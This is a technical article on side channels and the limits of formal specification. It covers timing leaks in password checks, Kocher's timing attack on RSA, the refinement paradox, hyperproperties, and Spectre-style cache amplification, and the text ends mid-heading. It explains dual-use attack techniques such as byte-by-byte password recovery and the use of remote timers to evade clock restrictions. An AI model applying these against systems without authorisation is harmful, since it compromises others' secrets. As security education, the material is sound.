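# Side channels and the limits of formal specifications

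## What a functional specification says and what it leaves out

A side channel is a measurable effect of a system's normal operation, such as its response time or power use, that reveals a secret. Side channels are a particular problem for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, because a system can meet its specification exactly and still leak secrets. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019), a study by Google engineers, counts any measurable property of a computer implementation as a potential side channel.

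### Specifications and implementations

A functional specification is a formal statement of which outputs and state changes a system must produce for which inputs. For a sorting routine, it might require that the output hold the same items as the input, in ascending order. An implementation is a program or chip meant to meet the specification. One specification usually has many implementations. Dozens of sorting methods meet the requirement above, and on a long list some are thousands of times faster than others. An implementation refines a specification when the specification allows everything the implementation does. Proving an implementation correct means proving that it refines its specification.

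A specification is an abstraction that includes only the facts about a system that its writer chooses to keep. *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers* (Kelsey, Schneier and colleagues, 1998) points out that a cipher can be viewed as a mathematical function from numbers to numbers, or as a concrete implementation of that function. Code-breakers had traditionally attacked the function, but an attack on an implementation can use much more information. For instance, the cipher IDEA multiplies numbers together, and some programs for it skip the multiplication when one of the numbers is zero. This makes encryption slightly faster, and an attacker can work back to the key from those small timing differences. The mathematical definition of IDEA doesn't include these differences, because a function has no running time.

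### The instruction set architecture

Computers are built in layers of abstraction, from circuits at the bottom to applications at the top. The most important layer here is the instruction set architecture (ISA), the processor specification that software relies on. It lists the instructions, the registers (small storage slots inside the processor) and the memory, and defines how each instruction changes the registers and memory.

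The idea dates from IBM's System/360, a line of six computer models announced in 1964. The fastest was about 50 times as fast as the slowest, and IBM wanted all six to run the same programs. In *Architecture of the IBM System/360*, Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks (1964) used the word "architecture" for the machine as a programmer sees it, separate from its circuits. They promised compatibility only for valid programs "whose logic will not depend implicitly upon time of execution". A program could still consult a timer explicitly, but the promise did not cover how long an instruction took.

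Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, formally defines the architectural state as the contents of the registers and memory, and the ISA as a function that takes one such state to the next, one instruction at a time. A real processor moves forward in clock cycles, and it keeps extra information to help it run faster, such as copies of recently used data and records of which way past branches went. The ISA does not describe this extra information, which is called the microarchitectural state.

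Reineke defines what it means for a simple processor, one that finishes at most one instruction per cycle, to implement an ISA correctly. The contents of its registers and memory after each completed instruction must match the sequence that the ISA defines, and they must not change in between. The definition doesn't limit how many cycles pass between completed instructions.

Reineke's toy processor has a division unit that takes 32 cycles for most divisions but only one when the divisor is 0 or 1. The processor still complies with its ISA, because every quotient is right. But anyone who can time a division learns whether the divisor was 0 or 1. If the divisor is part of a secret key, the shortcut leaks information about the key.

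This gap is deliberate. If IBM had fixed the duration of each instruction, it could not have sold a slow, cheap machine and a fast, expensive one that ran the same software. The designers of RISC-V, an open ISA that anyone may implement, made the same choice decades later. According to RISC-V's *Introduction*, they tried to remove any dependence on features such as the size of the blocks in which a processor caches data, partly for simplicity and partly "to allow maximum flexibility for alternative microarchitectures". In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), Buckley, Sison and colleagues, who work on proofs about the seL4 operating-system kernel, likewise attribute the omission to portability and manufacturers' freedom to optimize. Most of the speed that processors have gained from caching and guessing ahead depended on that freedom, because an ISA that prescribed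 the exact time of every memory read would have ruled out the cache.

### Two password checks

Suppose a device stores a 16-byte password, where each byte has one of 256 values. The specification requires its checking routine to take a 16-byte guess and return "yes" if all 16 bytes match the stored password, and "no" otherwise.

Two different routines can implement this specification. An early-exit routine compares the guess with the password byte by byte and returns "no" as soon as it finds a difference. A full-scan routine compares all 16 pairs of bytes, records whether any differed, and answers at the end. The two routines return the same answer for every possible password and guess, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart, and a proof that either one meets the specification would be sound.

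An attacker who can time the early-exit routine precisely enough to tell how many comparisons it made can find the password one byte at a time. The attacker fills the last 15 bytes with arbitrary values and tries each value from 0 to 255 in the first. A wrong value stops the routine after one comparison, while the right one lets it continue to a second. The attacker keeps the right value and finds the next byte the same way. Timing no longer helps at the sixteenth byte, but there the right value produces a "yes". Each byte takes at most 256 guesses, so the whole password takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096.

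The full-scan routine takes the same time for every guess, so a "no" eliminates only the one password the attacker tried. There are 256^16 possible passwords, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion guesses per second, trying them all would take around 10^22 years.

An attacker who learns only whether the whole password is correct may have to try every combination of bytes, so the numbers of possibilities for each byte multiply. If the running time also confirms each byte in turn, the attacker can guess the bytes one at a time, and the numbers add instead.

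Hobbyists carried out almost exactly this attack on Microsoft's Xbox 360 game console, whose start-up code compared a secret 16-byte value one byte at a time. Free60's *Timing Attack*, a page on a community wiki about the console, reports that a correct byte changes the timing by about 2,200 microseconds and that the attack takes 2,048 tries on average, half the maximum. At roughly two seconds per try, that comes to 68 minutes, close to the hour and ten minutes the page gives as normal.

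The early-exit design is also the obvious way to write such a routine, since there is usually no reason to continue after finding a difference. The specification of *memcmp*, the standard function in the C programming language for comparing two stretches of memory, covers only the result. The Linux manual page *memcmp(3)* warns against using the function on cryptographic secrets, because its running time depends on the data. The page also notes that POSIX, the common standard for Unix-like systems, includes no version whose running time depends only on the length.

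### Kinds of channel

The study of such leaks goes back to what Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, called the confinement problem. A customer gives private data to a service program that someone else wrote, and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson listed several ways it could do so. It could write the data to a file, or encode a few bits in the bill it sends. It could open and close files in a pattern, so that another program could read ones and zeros by checking whether a file was locked. Or it could vary how heavily it used the machine, so that a program running alongside could detect the changes in its own speed. This last signal is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson observed that suitable coding would get the message through reliably as long as the effect on performance was not zero.

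Lampson used "covert channel" for paths that nobody intended to carry information at all, such as the load on the machine, and put storage in a separate category. Usage has since shifted. A covert channel now means any path not meant for communication that a cooperating sender uses to pass information, so the file-locking trick counts as well. A side channel needs no cooperation: the victim runs innocent code, and the attacker picks up what that code gives away. (Buckley and colleagues treat side channels as a special case of covert channels, but keeping the words apart makes it easier to see who is doing what.)

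Both kinds can be timing channels, which the receiver reads by measuring how long something takes, or storage channels, which require no such measurement. The line between the two is not firm, because some leaks can be read either way. *Hints for Computer System Design* (Lampson, 1983) describes an example in Tenex, a 1970s time-sharing operating system whose password check stopped at the first wrong character. An attacker could exploit this without a clock by placing the guess in memory so that the character under test was the last one on a page, with no page after it. The system reported a bad password if that character was wrong, but a missing page if it was right, because the check had moved on to the next character. Finding a password of *n* characters took about 64*n* tries on average, compared with 128^*n*/2 for blind guessing. For eight characters, that is 512 tries instead of about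 36 quadrillion.

Timing became a serious concern for cryptography in 1996, when Paul Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed how to recover entire secret keys from running times. RSA and Diffie-Hellman, two widely used cryptosystems, compute a secret power of a number that the attacker may know. A simple program for this goes through the secret exponent bit by bit and does an extra multiplication whenever the bit is 1. The time each multiplication takes varies slightly with the numbers being multiplied.

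The attack recovers the exponent's bits in order, much as with the password. An attacker who knows the first few bits can repeat the victim's calculation up to that point. For each message, the attacker then predicts how long the next step would take if the next bit were 1 and if it were 0, and subtracts each prediction from the measured total. Subtracting the right predictions removes some of the variation between messages, so the remaining times lie closer together, while wrong predictions tend to spread them further apart. The attacker keeps the better guess and goes on to the next bit. The attacker can also detect mistakes, because after a wrong bit none of the later predictions fit.

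Kocher tried the statistical test on a cryptographic toolkit running on a 120-MHz Pentium computer. The multiplications took 1,168 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of only 12 microseconds, or about one percent. Even so, with 250 timed operations the test ranked a correct guess above an incorrect one 88.5 percent of the time. These measurements were accurate, and noisier ones would have required more samples. Kocher estimated that the number needed grows with the square of the noise, so a defender who added random delays a hundred times larger than the original variation would raise it from 1,000 to 10 million. That is more than most attackers could gather in practice, but cryptographers normally expect a far larger margin.

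### What a cache gives away

Kocher listed the cache among the causes of varying times, and it has since become a favourite target. A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data in blocks of fixed size. When a program reads an address, the processor checks the cache first. If the block containing that address is there, the read takes a few cycles. If not, the processor fetches the block from main memory, which may take hundreds of cycles, and stores it in the cache, usually replacing another block.

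A read puts the same value in the same register whether or not the block of memory was in the cache, so the two cases are identical in the ISA. But the time the read takes shows whether the block was cached, and hence whether something had used it recently. Reineke gives the example of a program that reads memory at a secret address and then at an address the attacker chooses. If the cache starts empty, the second read is fast only when both addresses lie in the same block, so the attacker can find the secret address's block by running the program with different addresses. With 32-byte blocks, this reveals all but the lowest five bits of the secret address, which only give a position inside the block. On a simple chip with no cache, the same program may take constant time. Its safety therefore depends on hardware details that the ISA omits.

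### Three ways to fail

A system can fail its owner in different ways that need different repairs, so it isn't useful to call them all bugs.

The simplest kind of failure is an implementation that violates its specification. A password routine that compared only the first eight bytes would accept wrong passwords, and testing or an attempted proof should reveal the error. Lampson noted in 1973 that the customer of a faulty service at least has incorrect outputs as evidence.

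A specification can also misstate what its authors wanted. Suppose it required a "yes" whenever the guess matches the password over the length of the guess. An empty guess would then open the device, and a routine that allowed this would be provably correct. A proof would not reveal the mistake, but a careful reader might notice it in the text, and the authors could fix it using terms the specification already has.

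The early-exit routine fails for another reason. Its specification has no variable for time, so a reader cannot find the leak by studying the definition of the password check. To require equal times for all guesses, the specification's writers would have to add time to the model and find a basis for reasoning about it, which the ISA does not provide. Lampson pointed out that a leak generally leaves the victim no sign that anything has happened.

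In a loose sense, a missing variable is also a misstatement, since the owner wanted secrecy and the specification didn't require it. Some cases are hard to classify. Tenex documented its reports of missing pages, so a sufficiently suspicious reader could have derived that attack from the documentation alone. A timing attack can't be derived this way because the specification leaves timing out. Mcilroy and colleagues make a similar distinction for Spectre, a family of attacks on processors that guess ahead. They class the weaknesses as fundamental design flaws rather than processor bugs, because the chips were working as designed. Reineke adds that a manufacturer can introduce an optimization next year that makes today's safe programs leak, without breaking any guarantee in the ISA.

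## Why a proof of correct behaviour does not imply secrecy

The early-exit password routine leaks through its running time, which its specification doesn't describe. A verified program can also leak a secret through its specified output, because the usual correctness proof checks each run separately, whereas secrecy depends on how runs with different secrets compare.

### Traces and refinement

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, represent a run of a system as a trace, the sequence of states that the system passes through. They represent the system itself as the set T of all traces it can produce. A trace property P is also a set of traces, namely the acceptable ones. A system satisfies the property when every trace it can produce is acceptable:

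T ⊆ P

One example is the rule that a program must not write to the network after reading a file. An auditor could check each trace independently of the others, rejecting any in which a network write follows a file read.

Refinement is also set inclusion. If an implementation I and a specification S describe the same variables, I refines S when I ⊆ S. If S satisfies a trace property P, then S ⊆ P, so I ⊆ P and the implementation satisfies P too. Engineers can therefore prove a trace property once, about a short, abstract specification, and rely on it for thousands of lines of code.

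An implementation usually has fewer behaviours than its specification allows. For instance, a specification might allow a list in any order and let the programmer choose one. This is called nondeterminism, but it doesn't mean that the program behaves randomly.

### Noninterference

Suppose that one user of a system, High, holds a secret, and another, Low, must not learn it. Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982, requires that High's activity make no difference to what Low observes. Buckley and colleagues explain it by comparing two runs that start from the same state except for High's secret. If Low can't tell the runs apart, no information has flowed from High to Low. For a program that computes an output f(l, h) from a public input l and a secret h, the condition is:

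f(l, h) = f(l, h′) for all l, h and h′

A more general version, observational determinism, also covers systems that keep running and producing output:

for all t and t′ in T: if t[0] =L t′[0], then t ≈L t′

Here t[0] is the first state of trace t, =L means Low can't distinguish two states, and ≈L means Low can't distinguish two whole traces.

No single trace can show that a system violates this condition. If Low sees the number 7 in one trace, we need another trace, with a different secret, to tell whether Low would still have seen 7.

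A password check can't satisfy strict noninterference, because its answer has to depend on the password. Practical policies therefore permit some release of secret information. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of noninterference that lets information pass from High to Low only through a designated intermediary.

### The refinement paradox

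Buckley and colleagues give the example of a function meant to generate random numbers. Its specification allows it to return any integer, and anyone may call it. A programmer could implement it by returning the value of a secret variable. The secret is an integer, so this code refines the specification, and a proof of its correctness would be sound.

The same example works with a single bit. Write (h, o) for a run with secret h and output o. The specification allows either output with either secret:

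S = {(0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1)}

Someone who knows only that the system behaves as S allows learns nothing about h from seeing o. The implementation that outputs the secret has two of these runs:

I = {(0,0), (1,1)}

I is a subset of S, so it is a valid refinement, yet anyone who sees its output knows the secret.

In *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, Jaeger and Hardin (2009) specify an operation in B, a formal development method used in industry. The operation returns either "true" or "false". They then refine it into one that returns the next bit of a private key at each call, so 256 calls would leak a 256-bit key. They imagine a malicious developer, but an honest one might cause a similar leak by returning whatever happened to be in a reused piece of memory.

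A specification can preserve secrecy while a correct implementation of it leaks the secret, a problem known as the refinement paradox. Mantel (2001), in *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement*, traces the discussion back to a 1989 paper by Jeremy Jacob. Graham-Cumming and Sanders (1991), in *On the refinement of non-interference*, already treated the problem as known and proposed a way to avoid it.

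*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) showed that many secrecy requirements aren't trace properties, so the problem exists even before refinement. Suppose a system can produce every possible trace. Low learns nothing about High's actions, because whatever Low sees is compatible with anything High might have done. If secrecy were a trace property P, every trace of this system would have to be in P. P would then contain all traces, and every system would count as secure, even one that copies High's input straight to Low's output.

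Researchers have disagreed about what is at fault. The Oxford computer scientist Bill Roscoe blamed the specification. McIver and Morgan, in *A probabilistic approach to information hiding*, quote his remark that it would take "a high order of sophistry" to call a process secure if it may behave insecurely. Their own measure of leakage is consistent with his view, because it assumes the worst choice that a specification permits. By that measure, a specification that allows any 32-bit output permits a leak of up to 32 bits per call. In later work, Carroll Morgan instead blames the definition of refinement, because it ignores what an attacker can learn.

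McIver and Morgan also doubt that "paradox" is the right word. They point out that refinement doesn't preserve speed either, and that nobody finds this paradoxical. Jaeger and Hardin similarly argue that refinement compares the results that programs produce, whereas confidentiality restricts how they produce them.

### Which hyperproperties survive

Clarkson and Schneider's solution was to move up one level. A hyperproperty H is a set of acceptable systems, where each system is itself a set of traces. A system satisfies the hyperproperty when it belongs to that set:

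T ∈ H

Any trace property P can be restated as a hyperproperty H, the set of all subsets of P. But hyperproperties can also express requirements that depend on several runs at once, such as noninterference or a limit of one second on the mean response time over all runs. Under that limit, a slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

A hyperproperty survives every refinement of this kind exactly when it is subset-closed, meaning that a system that satisfies it still does after any of its traces are removed. Observational determinism is subset-closed because a violation requires two traces that look the same to Low at first and then differ, and removing traces can't create such a pair.

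Generalized noninterference, a weaker condition designed for nondeterministic systems, fails the test:

for all t1 and t2 in T, there is a t3 in T with the High inputs of t1 and the Low events of t2

Anything Low might see must be compatible with anything High might enter. With h as High's input and o as what Low sees, the four-run specification S satisfies this condition but the implementation I does not. Combining the secret from (0,0) with the output from (1,1) gives the run (0,1), which the condition requires but the refinement removed. Refinement can break the response-time limit in the same way, since removing the fast runs raises the mean.

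Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, distinguish hyperproperties that use only "for all" from those that also use "there is". A hyperproperty that requires only that something hold for all combinations of runs survives refinement. One that also requires some further run to exist may not, because refinement might remove that run. In that case, they can guarantee in general only that the property carries over to an implementation with exactly the same behaviours as the specification.

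The "for all" kind is also easier to prove. An engineer can check observational determinism by modelling two copies of the system running side by side, with the same public inputs and different secrets, and proving that Low's views of the two always match. This is an ordinary trace property of the combined system, so existing proof methods apply. Clarkson and Schneider generalized the method to any hyperproperty whose violations involve at most k finite traces, using k copies.

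### Repairs

The simplest repair is to write a specification that determines everything Low can observe, which leaves the implementer no choice that could leak a secret. Roscoe and others developed determinism-based definitions of security in the 1990s, and seL4's confidentiality proofs use a deterministic specification. In *A Verified Information-Flow Architecture* (2015), a strong form of noninterference that limits nondeterminism also carries over to refinements.

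The approach requires the specification to settle details its author would rather leave open. Jaeger and Hardin call it impractical, partly because most of the specification languages they consider can't express the requirement that a specification leave nothing open. Buckley and colleagues add that it works only if the specification can include all the information on which the system's decisions depend. In *Checking noninterference in Timed CSP*, Roscoe and Huang (2013) found the determinism test unworkable in a language for describing processes that interact over time, because many such processes have no deterministic refinement.

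Determinism is an awkward requirement for a random-number generator. McIver and Morgan's framework offers a better one, because it distinguishes probability from a choice that the specification leaves open. A program that always returns 1 refines "return 0 or 1", but only another fair coin flip refines a fair coin flip. If the specification required each 32-bit integer to be returned with equal probability, whatever the secret, code that returned the secret would violate it.

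In *The Shadow Knows*, Morgan (2007) leaves the choices open and changes the definition of refinement. He considers programs with a visible variable v and a hidden variable h, and an attacker who knows the source code. The "shadow" H is the set of values that h could still have, given what the attacker has seen. Suppose a program secretly picks h from {0, 1, 2, 3} and then sets v to the remainder when h is divided by 2. An attacker who sees v = 1 knows that h is odd, so H = {1, 3}.

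Morgan's refinement requires that an implementation never reveal more to the attacker than the specification could have. For every outcome (v, h, HI) of the implementation, the specification must have a possible outcome (v, h, HS) with the same v and h, where HS ⊆ HI. This rules out the random-number leak, because choosing v freely leaves the shadow unchanged, while setting v to h shrinks it to {h}.

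Under this definition, a program that sets v to h and immediately overwrites it with 0 must count as leaking h, even though v ends up as 0. Suppose the next step is "choose any v". The overwriting is then redundant, so a programmer may delete it and refine "choose any v" to "leave v alone", which leaves the secret in v. Each change is harmless by ordinary rules, so if the result leaks, the original must have leaked as well. Similar reasoning led Morgan to assume that the attacker can see which branch a program takes. Kammüller (2024), in *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework*, has since used the shadow to state conditions for secure refinement in Isabelle, a proof assistant.

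Mantel's repair starts from a proof that the specification is secure and a list of behaviours the designer wants to remove. His refinement operators add behaviours to this list or take some off it, so that the refined specification stays secure and needs no new security proof.

### A missing property and a missing variable

In the random-number example, the model includes both the secret and the output, but the specification does not require the output to be independent of the secret. Adding noninterference to the requirements, in a form that refinement preserves, supplies the missing property.

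A second gap arises when a specification omits a variable, as the password check's specification omits time. A noninterference theorem about a model doesn't cover anything the model leaves out. McLean mentioned both gaps in a 1994 footnote. He wrote that removing possible outputs can open a channel that previously carried nothing, and that lower-level details can introduce new channels.

Jaeger and Hardin specify a login manager with an operation that may list the existing accounts in any order. A malicious developer can satisfy this specification by listing them in ascending order if the administrator's password is below a chosen guess, and in descending order otherwise. By varying the guess, an accomplice can halve the range of possible passwords with each call, so a trillion possibilities would take about 40 calls.

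Jaeger and Hardin then repair the specification by requiring the list to be a fixed function of the set of accounts, so its order can no longer depend on the password. But the developer can still write a valid refinement that waits 10 units of time if the password is below the guess and 20 otherwise, and then returns the required list.

To put this formally, fix the guess and the set of accounts. Let s be 1 if the password is below the guess and 0 if not, and let L be the required list. In a model without time, the operation has two runs of the form (s, output):

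{(0, L), (1, L)}

The output is the same for both secrets, so noninterference holds and anyone can prove it. With the waiting time as a third component, the same two runs are:

{(0, L, 20), (1, L, 10)}

An observer with a clock can tell them apart and so learn s. The proof about the first set is correct, because the outputs are equal when the third component is left out, but it doesn't apply to an observer who sees that component.

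Lamport and Schneider's analysis also covers implementations with variables that the specification lacks. They use a mapping g to turn each state of the implementation into a state of the specification. A "for all" hyperproperty then still holds of the implementation when its states are mapped through g. But they warn that this result may not be useful. For generalized noninterference, it is useful for security only if the parts labelled "secret" and "public" together determine every variable. In the login example, g discards the waiting time, which is part of neither the secret nor the public output.

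The preservation theorem in *A Verified Information-Flow Architecture* explicitly requires every observer of the concrete machine to have a counterpart on the abstract machine who sees the corresponding events. An attacker who measures execution time has no such counterpart if the abstract machine has no clock.

Which leaks a repair detects depends on what it assumes the attacker can see. Morgan's definition would reject the refinement with two waiting times, because that refinement branches on the password and Morgan assumes the attacker sees branches. But it would accept a program that divides by a hidden number in a single step and stores the result in a hidden variable. Reineke's toy processor takes a shortcut for easy divisions, so running that step on it leaks information about the divisor.

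Sun and colleagues use a stricter form of refinement to detect information leaks. In one of their examples, a thread may send messages to a second thread, but no information may flow back. The abstract specification silently drops a message if the receiver's queue is full. One implementation returns an error code instead, so the receiver can signal to the sender by choosing when to empty its queue. An ordinary refinement proof can miss this because it may compare only the contents of the queues. Sun and colleagues require each step of the implementation either to leave every thread's view unchanged or to match an abstract step that the security policy treats the same way. This requirement exposes the leak even though the specification has no variable for the error code, because their model of the implementation has one. With this method they found two covert channels in the multicore version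 of ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems. Researchers had already reported both channels in the single-core version. Sun and colleagues don't model time in either the specification or the implementation, and they state that they don't treat it as observable.

A formal specification can include time. Clarkson and Schneider leave the contents of a state open, so a state can record a clock. The comparison between runs must then include the clock, which standard definitions might not do. The version of observational determinism they formalize treats two traces as equivalent if they differ only in how many times a state repeats. In a model with one state per clock cycle and no visible clock, a wait of 10 cycles would therefore look the same to Low as a wait of 20.

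A proof that treats execution time as visible to an attacker needs timing information that the instruction set architecture (ISA) omits. A leakage contract can supply this information by extending the ISA with a statement of what each instruction may reveal. Even then, a theorem about time would not cover power use, which the model would have to represent with a separate variable.

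## How hidden processor state becomes readable through time

A cache changes how long a program takes but not what it computes. Even so, a program can store a bit in the cache, erase the bit from registers and memory, and recover it later with a clock. In their study of Spectre, Mcilroy and colleagues give a small mathematical model of this process. The model describes any machine that simulates another, so it covers software emulators as well as processors.

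### Many hidden states for each visible one

The model has two machines. The first is the architecture, which corresponds to the ISA. It is a function α that takes a program ρ and an architectural state σ and returns the next state:

α(ρ, σ) = σ′

The second machine, m, is the processor. Its states μ include extra information, such as the contents of the cache. A function R, the simulation relation, discards this information. If μ consists of the registers, the memory and a list of cached addresses, then R(μ) is just the registers and memory. Many processor states can therefore map to the same architectural state, and at least one must map to each architectural state that software can observe.

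The processor m implements the architecture correctly if the following holds for all observable states σ and σ′:

whenever α takes σ to σ′ in n1 steps, there are hidden states μ and μ′ and a number n2 such that R(μ) = σ, R(μ′) = σ′, and m takes μ to μ′ in n2 steps

Like Reineke's definition, this one sets no limit on how long the processor takes, because nothing connects n2 to n1.

The definition is also lenient in requiring only that some hidden state for each σ lead to the right result. A customer would want every hidden state to do so. But even if the definition required this, n2 would still be free, and the leak depends only on n2.

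### Writing a bit and reading it back

In the paper's simplified cache, reading a cached address takes one step. Reading an uncached address takes two, because the machine first spends a step adding the address to the cache. Suppose the cache has room for a single address. A program receives a secret bit, reads address A if the bit is 1 and address B if it is 0, and then erases both the bit and the value it read. Either way it finishes in the same architectural state, φ. Later, a program reads address A:

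| Secret bit | Architectural state after writing | Address in the cache | Steps needed to read A | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | φ | B | 2 | contents of A |
| 1 | φ | A | 1 | contents of A |

The first program is a write mechanism. It sorts the hidden states into two groups, one for each value of the bit, although R maps both groups to φ. The later read of A takes a different amount of time for each group. Reading a clock before and after that read completes the read mechanism by putting the elapsed time in a register.

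The write and the read of A both satisfy the definition of correctness. The first program ends in φ, as the architecture requires, and the read returns the right value in both cases.

The clock is a special case. In the model, the next architectural state depends only on the current one, so two runs in the same architectural state φ can't later read different times. A program may safely count its instructions, because that count depends only on architectural state. But Mcilroy and colleagues acknowledge that a counter of microarchitectural steps breaks the abstraction. A real ISA can include such a counter without contradiction by leaving its exact readings unspecified. A chip then complies even if its readings depend on the cache, which is another case of the refinement paradox.

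A program can also store more than one bit at a time. To store a number from 0 to 255, it reads one of 256 addresses, and the receiver times all 256 to see which is fast. Mcilroy and colleagues usually stored four to eight bits this way. Storing each bit at its own address would need fewer addresses, but other activity on the machine would be more likely to corrupt the result.

### The amplification lemma

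On a fast processor, reading from the nearest cache may take 3 cycles, and reading from the next one may take 12. At 3 GHz, the difference of 9 cycles lasts 3 nanoseconds. Many programming languages offer only clocks that tick every 1,000 nanoseconds, so timing a single read will usually show no difference.

By the amplification lemma, repetition makes the timing difference visible. A program uses a trigger, which is code that puts the hidden state into its fast or slow condition, and an opportunity, which is code whose running time depends on that condition. The program runs the pair in a loop and then checks the clock once. It executes the same number of architectural steps whichever bit it is sending, but the small differences in time add up.

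The lemma requires a clock that never runs backwards and keeps roughly steady time. If C(n) is the reading after n steps, there must be an average rate r, greater than zero, and a fixed bound B such that:

|C(n) − rn| ≤ B for all n

With δ as the difference in steps between a slow and a fast run of the opportunity, the lemma gives this number of repetitions, rounded up:

max(B, B/r) / δ

At 3 GHz, a 1,000-nanosecond clock ticks once every 3,000 cycles. Counting each cycle as a step, r is 1/3,000. The reading is never more than one tick off, so B is 1 and B/r is 3,000. Dividing by the 9-cycle difference per repetition gives 333.3, which rounds up to 334 repetitions. Over those repetitions, the difference grows to 334 × 9 = 3,006 cycles, just over one tick.

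The paper gives the looping program but doesn't write out a proof, which is short for a clock that ticks regularly. If the program starts just after a tick, a delay of 3,006 cycles must include at least one more tick. If it starts at an arbitrary moment, its measurement of a run can be off by up to a tick in either direction, so it needs a difference of two ticks, which takes 667 repetitions. The definition also allows some irregular clocks for which 334 repetitions may be too few even with a well-timed start. These corrections change the number of repetitions, but not the conclusion that some finite number is enough.

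The lemma also assumes that every slow run takes longer than every fast one. On a real machine, interrupts and other programs disturb the times, but repetition helps here as well. Suppose the time of each repetition varies randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 90 cycles, ten times the signal of 9 cycles. Over 10,000 repetitions, the signal adds up to 90,000 cycles, while the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of repetitions, to 9,000 cycles.

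### What coarser clocks achieve

A coarser clock requires more repetitions for each bit. If one repetition takes 100 nanoseconds, a clock that ticks every microsecond requires 334 repetitions per bit, and the program can leak about 30,000 bits per second. A clock that ticks every millisecond requires 333,334 repetitions per bit, and the rate falls to about 30 bits per second. The rate falls in proportion to the tick length, but no finite tick length reduces it to zero.

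The attacks that McIlroy and colleagues built follow this pattern. They leaked over 1,000 bytes per second from a C++ program with a precise cycle counter, and over 10 bytes per second from JavaScript with a coarse clock. The two programs differed in more than their clocks, so the ratio between these rates is only a rough guide to the effect of clock precision.

Amplification makes a timing difference larger, so one reading may be enough to detect it. Averaging instead combines many readings of the original difference. Hornetz, Ebert and colleagues (2026) point out in *PhotoFinish* that averaging can't recover a difference if the fast and slow cases always give the same clock reading. It works only if something varies between measurements, such as when the program starts. Even then it is slow. If a run crosses a tick half the time on a clock that ticks every 1,000 nanoseconds, an extra 3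 nanoseconds raises that to 50.3 percent, and it takes hundreds of thousands of readings to distinguish the two rates reliably.

Some caches also allow amplification without simple repetition, because a single change of state can set off a long series of further misses. In *Optimization and Amplification of Cache Side Channel Signals* (2023), Kaplan, an engineer at the chipmaker AMD, amplified cache signals enough to read them with a clock as coarse as 100 milliseconds. That interval is over 30 million times the 3-nanosecond difference in the earlier example.

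An attacker may also use a remote clock. Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs thousands of customers' programs in one process, freezes each program's clock while the program computes. It also forbids extra threads, which a program could use to build a clock by counting. In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) got around these restrictions by exchanging messages with a separate timing program before and after each measurement. Even a timer over 1,200 kilometres away was stable to within hundreds of microseconds. An earlier attack used 250,000 repetitions per bit and leaked 120 bits per hour. With better amplification of timing differences, the new attack leaked up to 12 bits per second from a test program on the live service, at 99.16 percent accuracy. Cloudflare responded with stricter memory isolation and better attack detection.

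Hornetz and colleagues compare timings without a clock. They run two threads at once, one with the operation under test and the other with a reference operation. When each thread finishes, it writes its own value to the same memory location. The second write replaces the first, so the remaining value shows which thread finished last. This works if the reference thread finishes after a fast operation but before a slow one, and a calibrated delay can adjust the comparison. On all 38 processors they tested, which covered four ISAs, the method distinguished data in the nearest cache from data in main memory. It also worked inside a web browser.

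Removing every clock from a system is not enough to stop such leaks. The clock in the model is one of several ways to observe time. Another is the order of two writes in a race, which needs only parallel threads and shared memory.

### Whether nearly every optimization leaks

McIlroy and colleagues go beyond caches and offer two arguments for their claim that programs can observe nearly all microarchitectural optimizations through amplification or a similar technique.

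A useful optimization makes programs some percentage faster however long they run, so a program can trigger it as often as it likes. An optimization that stopped working after a certain number of uses would save only a fixed amount of time, which would become negligible in a long run. Optimizations also respond to local conditions, such as recent branches or memory reads, so an attacker who triggers one in a loop can keep the loop's own bookkeeping from interfering with those conditions.

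They also consider a processor that tracks the time it has saved and later adds delays to cancel it out. For the clock to stay accurate, the processor would have to really wait, losing the time the optimization saved. They conclude that hiding the savings completely amounts to not optimizing.

These arguments are informal, although the paper claims at the start of its next part to have "proved" that any such optimization is ultimately observable. Formally, it only defines correctness and the two mechanisms and states a lemma about any trigger and opportunity that already differ in time. It doesn't define "optimization" precisely enough to prove that every optimization has such a pair.

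Newer research nevertheless supports the claim for a wide range of hardware. Hornetz and colleagues also used their race to detect delays in address translation, in powering up units for wide arithmetic, and in calculations with extremely small numbers. *GATEBLEED* (2025) exploits a power-saving feature of some processors, which turn off parts of their matrix-multiplication unit when it is idle. This makes the next multiplication slower. A single matrix instruction could turn a 200-cycle cache miss into a difference of about 11,000 cycles.

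An optimization can be observable without leaking anything. If a manufacturer replaces a multiplier that always takes four cycles with one that always takes three, any program can measure the improvement, but it learns nothing about anyone's data because the time is the same for all data and all hidden states. Timing leaks a secret only if it depends on something the secret can influence.

An attacker may also be unable to repeat the trigger. The lemma's program runs the trigger itself, so it must already hold the bit or have some way to make the hardware act on it repeatedly. A cooperating sender can do this, and so can a Spectre attack that makes the processor read the same secret many times. But a victim program might use a secret only once. The attacker must then amplify the single trace it left, and Schwarzl and colleagues report that interrupts limited some amplification methods to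 timing differences of less than half a millisecond.

Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2016) claim more carefully in *Your Processor Leaks Information* that any microarchitectural state that depends on past execution and affects the speed of later execution potentially creates a timing channel, "unless explicit steps are taken to close it". This claim excludes the faster multiplier and allows for a defence.

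One such defence is to deny programs access to real time and give them only virtual time, which doesn't depend on how fast the hardware runs. A virtual clock falls outside the lemma because it does not follow microarchitectural steps. Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, mention systems that work this way but consider the approach infeasible except in extremely constrained settings. As the remote timers used against Cloudflare illustrate, a program that can exchange messages with the outside world can usually find out the time.

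### Keeping an optimization inside one program

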